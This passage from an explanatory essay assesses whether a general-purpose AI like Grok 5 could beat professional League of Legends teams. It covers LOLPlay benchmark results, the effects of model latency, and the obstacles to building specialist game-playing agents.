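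By then, the match would be different. Bilibili Gaming, a Chinese team, won the 2026 world championship in November, so T1 is no longer the obvious choice for "the best human team". Riot also plans a large update for 2027, called New Dawn, with a refreshed map and gameplay changes (Takahashi, 2026, *At Worlds esports event, Riot Games unveils League of Legends*).

### What the two limits would control

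The camera rule limits what the AI can observe, and the speed rule limits how quickly it can act. Both would remove advantages that earlier programs had.

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar received lists of units with exact positions and health. An AI that sees only a monitor has to identify champions, minions and spells in moving images, read health bars and watch the small overview map. It would presumably also have to move the in-game camera to see other parts of the map, as the developer miscellaneousstuff points out in *TLoL*. Grok may be weak at handling images. Musk said in September that Grok 4.7's handling of inputs such as images still needed fixing, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).

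The speed rule would stop a program from winning by dodging every spell at the last instant, but the organisers would have to decide how to measure speed. A limit on average click rate would still allow short bursts of fast clicking like AlphaStar's against MaNa.

The two limits leave at least five other matters open.

*Click accuracy.* Many League spells travel in a straight line and miss if the player aims badly. Suppose two players each cast ten such spells at the same speed, and one lands nine while the other lands six. The more accurate player does 50% more damage without breaking either of Musk's rules. The camera would reduce this advantage a little, because the AI would have to estimate its target's position from a picture.

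*Communication.* Professionals talk by voice, and warning teammates about an approaching enemy takes about a second. Five copies of a model could exchange everything on their five screens almost instantly, and a single model controlling all five champions would not need to communicate. Organisers could restrict the copies to short spoken or written messages.

OpenAI Five practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. If Grok 5 practised on a similar scale, a win would still be impressive, but it wouldn't support Musk's claim that the model can learn any game by reading its instructions and experimenting a little. To test that claim, the organisers would need to limit how much Grok practised or at least publish the amount.

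Professional teams now play series under Fearless Draft, which bars both sides from picking any champion already played in the series. Tech Times' *Gen.G Sweep KT Rolster 3-0* (2026) called the depth of each team's champion pool the key to one qualifying series. A team needs 25 different champions to play five games. A program limited to 17 characters, as OpenAI Five was, would run out in the fourth game even if its opponents never picked or banned any of them. The two teams use 40 champions in the first four games, as many characters as Tencent's Honor of Kings agents could play.

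If the match used the game's current patch, or version, a program trained on an older one would be at a disadvantage. If the organisers fixed the patch months ahead, the program could train on it for the equivalent of thousands of years of play, while the professionals would have to keep practising the newer patches used in their tournaments.

### LOLPlay

*LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) provides the best evidence of how well today's general-purpose models play League. Yu wrote 36 tasks, each with a different champion and a time limit of 5 to 20 minutes, and ran them in the real game without pausing it. The models received screenshots and responded with mouse and keyboard actions, such as right-clicking a spot to walk there or pressing Q to cast a spell. The game kept the camera centred on the champion, so the models didn't have to move it.

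The tasks had 82 requirements in all, between one and six each, which a program checked using data from the game. In one task, Syndra had to buy a particular item within seven minutes. In another, Cho'Gath had to reach level 6, learn his strongest ability and gain 350 maximum health within nine minutes. Talon had to kill an enemy champion within five minutes without dying. In 26 of the tasks there were no other champions on the map, only minions, monsters and turrets. The other ten had enemy bots set to beginner difficulty, and three of those also had an allied bot.

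Yu tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and a fast model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Each model attempted each task once per setting, for a total of 324 runs. Each run lasted at most 100 responses. The table's last column is 60 divided by the average response time.

| Model | Effort | Tasks completed (of 36) | Requirements met, averaged over tasks | Seconds per response | Responses per minute |
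|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 9 (25.0%) | 37.7% | 7.47 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 9 (25.0%) | 40.3% | 8.39 | 7.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | High | 6 (16.7%) | 33.7% | 16.67 | 3.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 5 (13.9%) | 32.1% | 8.90 | 6.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 4 (11.1%) | 31.3% | 11.44 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | High | 4 (11.1%) | 24.0% | 10.26 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | Low | 2 (5.6%) | 22.2% | 2.81 | 21.4 |
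| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | Medium | 1 (2.8%) | 20.0% | 3.05 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | High | 0 | 18.1% | 4.67 | 12.8 |

Two people who had each played more than 200 matches of League completed all 36 tasks under the same conditions. At about half an hour a match, that is at least 100 hours of practice each, a tiny fraction of a professional's. The tasks are therefore well within reach of an experienced amateur.

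The models did best at tasks that take little skill, such as reaching a low level, since a champion gains experience by standing near enemy minions as they die. Of the 40 successful runs, 38 were in tasks about earning resources or developing the champion. The other two were in a combat task that only required the champion Malphite to reach level 5 without dying more than once. No model completed a task about staying healthy, cooperating with a bot or capturing an objective on the map.

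| Requirement | Times met, all runs |
|---|---|
| Learn an ability to a given rank | 25 of 36 |
| Reach a given level | 52 of 108 |
| Own a particular item | 4 of 9 |
| Kill a given number of minions or monsters | 10 of 144 |
| Personally kill an enemy champion | 0 of 45 |
| Help an allied bot kill a champion | 0 of 27 |

The percentage of requirements met overstates the models' ability, because some requirements, such as staying alive, are easiest to meet by doing nothing. DeepSeek's model met more of the requirements to avoid something than either OpenAI model did. In one run with Malphite, it sent 101 right-clicks and was still at level 1 near its own base when the run ended, but it got half marks for the task because it had met the limit on deaths.

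Even the successes don't show much skill. In the Cho'Gath task, Astra at medium effort took about seven minutes to reach level 6, learn the ability and gain more than twice the health it needed, but it died twice on the way.

### What seven seconds costs

Astra took 7.47 seconds per response, so it made about eight decisions a minute. At high effort it took 16.67 seconds, or fewer than four decisions a minute. A response could include several actions, but Astra chose them all from the same screenshot, so the later ones relied on even older information.

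Astra's fastest response took 7.47 seconds, about 30 times as long as the quarter of a second people take to respond to a simple signal. In that time, an enemy champion walking at a typical early speed of about 340 units a second would cover some 2,500 units, nearly four times the attack range of Caitlyn, one of the longest-range champions. If Astra clicked on an enemy in a screenshot, the enemy could be well outside Caitlyn's range by the time the click arrived.

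The delay also helps explain why the models landed so few final blows on minions. Early in a match, a wave of about six minions comes down each lane roughly every 30 seconds. Astra could make about four decisions per wave, and each had to predict whether a minion would be nearly dead seven seconds later.

In an extreme case, a run with Warwick, one of Astra's responses took 144.6 seconds. Warwick had to kill a Voidgrub, a neutral monster, and then destroy a turret. Astra's screenshot showed him fighting Voidgrubs about nine minutes into the game. While Astra was working on its reply, Warwick killed one and then died. By the time Astra's clicks went through, he was at his base and an inactivity warning was on the screen. One of the clicks meant for the fight landed on the warning box. Warwick never destroyed the turret.

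Musk's limit on reaction time would not affect models like these, because they are already much slower than people. Speed isn't their only problem. DeepSeek's model answered in under three seconds at low effort and made more than twice as many decisions per run as Astra, but it completed only two tasks, while Astra completed nine. In a run with Lee Sin, DeepSeek's model kept clicking in the wrong places, spent many of its 100 responses stuck in the item shop, and finished at level 1 without killing any minions. Astra also failed that task but reached level 3.

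More reasoning didn't help any of the models complete more tasks. Astra's drop from nine completed tasks to six at high effort is consistent with slower answers hurting performance, but with one attempt per task it could easily be chance. Sol was slower at medium effort than at high. Yu didn't run a paused version of the tasks, so the results don't show how many failures came from delay and how many from misreading the screen or planning badly.

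The basic problems are much the same as a year earlier. The day after Musk's post, the programmer Surya Dantuluri told Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, to play League on his computer. He reported that it clicked and typed fairly well but didn't win because it was too slow. miscellaneousstuff thought it also moved imprecisely and had trouble telling objects apart, though it adjusted as it played.

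### Why there is no specialist agent

Yu notes that the LOLPlay scores do not measure how well specially trained agents would play. OpenAI Five and Tencent's agents have beaten professionals in similar games, but nobody has published a comparable result for League. There are four obstacles to achieving one.

The first is access to the game. Valve lets programs control heroes in Dota 2 through an official interface, and Blizzard does the same for StarCraft II. Riot's public interfaces can set up a custom match and report some facts about it, which is how Yu prepared and scored the LOLPlay tasks, but they don't let a program control a champion. Riot also encrypts the game's data and runs Vanguard, anti-cheat software that works at the deepest level of the operating system. It has good reason to do this, because researchers need much the same tools to let a program play as cheaters use.

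The second is training speed. OpenAI Five played its 45,000 years of games in ten months. At normal speed, that would take about 54,000 matches running at once, nonstop. By comparison, the time limits of all 324 LOLPlay runs add up to about 51 hours. A team would need a version of League that runs without graphics, faster than normal and in thousands of copies. If the agent had to learn from screen images, as Musk proposed, the computers would also have to draw every frame.

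The third is the number of champions. League has 173, and the largest pool in which a MOBA agent has been shown to beat professionals is Tencent's 40. When OpenAI tried to expand from 18 heroes to 25, progress slowed well short of professional level.

The fourth obstacle is that patches arrive faster than a team could retrain an agent from scratch. New Dawn could be much more disruptive than an ordinary patch.

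Hobbyists have run into most of these obstacles. The TLoL project, which gave *TLoL* its name, tried to build an AI that plays League at a human level. It extracted more than 10,000 recorded games from three seasons as training data. But its tools needed to know where the running game stores each piece of information, and those locations kept changing, so the developer had to find them repeatedly. The project ended early because the task was so difficult, and Vanguard has since made such tools harder to build.

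Other projects avoided the problem by using an unofficial copy of the game based on patch 4.20, from 2014. It runs offline, so agents can train on it at scale, but only one champion, Ezreal, works properly, and the copy has no minions. Mustafa Eyceoz and Justin Lee, at Columbia University, used it to train an agent that beat both a scripted bot and human players in one-against-one fights. These fights are much simpler than a five-against-five match, in which minions provide much of each team's gold.

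Riot makes its own bots for new players to practice against. Players can't enter ranked matches until they reach level 30, and before then they can play against bots at introductory, beginner or intermediate difficulty, as Lee and colleagues describe. The enemy bots in LOLPlay were set to beginner difficulty, and the models still couldn't kill them.

These obstacles depend mostly on what Riot allows. miscellaneousstuff argues that any serious attempt would be far easier with Riot's help, either through an offline version of the game server or an interface for controlling champions in games on Riot's own computers. Tencent owns Riot and built the Honor of Kings agents, so one group of companies already has both the game and the expertise.

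### Does Dota 2 already answer the question?

When Musk made his proposal, lolnow.gg's *Elon Musk wants Grok 5 to play against the "best human team"* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI Five had already beaten the reigning world champions 2–0 in Dota 2. The comparison is a good one because Dota 2 and League share the same basic design. Honor of Kings is even closer to League, and Tencent's agents beat professional teams there as well. Both systems responded in about a fifth of a second, so holding them to a human reaction time would probably have weakened them without making them easy to beat. Chips are also faster and training methods better than in 2019. On this view, nobody with enough money and access has seriously tried to build an AI for League.

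However, both systems won with fewer than half of their game's heroes. Professional League has no such restriction, and Fearless Draft makes a small pool an even bigger handicap than it would have been in 2019. Both systems also received exact data about what their team could see, so they didn't have to find enemies in an image. Both matches against OG took place on the same day, which gave the humans no chance to study the program between them. Professionals who played 20 games each against a strong StarCraft program won more as they learned its habits, and a League team with the same opportunity might too.

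Playing from screen images may be less of a barrier than it looks. DeepMind's agents for Quake, a fast game, learned from small, coarse images and still beat strong human players. But a League screen has far more to read, including ten health bars, spell recharge times and an overview map in the corner. Nobody has shown professional-level play from images alone in any MOBA.

The answer therefore depends on the conditions of the match. If Riot gave developers access to the game and allowed a restricted pool of champions, a well-funded team could probably train a specialized AI to beat professionals, as OpenAI did in Dota 2 and Tencent did in Honor of Kings. Success also seems plausible with every champion available and frequent patches, but the Dota 2 result is much weaker evidence for that.

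Musk's version is the hardest, because it requires a general-purpose model that plays through a camera. Grok 5 may also be slow. Musk has said it will have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 4, and larger models usually take longer to answer. He also said it would understand live video, but it would need to respond in a fraction of a second, and no model in LOLPlay came close to that.

A general-purpose model might make up for its slowness by writing a fast program to play for it, as Astra did in StarCraft II. Running its own code helped Astra a great deal in Aggarwal and Welleck's live minigames. In League, though, the program would have to find units on the screen, while in StarCraft it received exact lists of them through the game's interface. Yu's models couldn't use this approach because they could only send mouse and keyboard actions. Repeating the 36 LOLPlay tasks with code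 allowed would show whether a program can get a model its first kill against a beginner bot.
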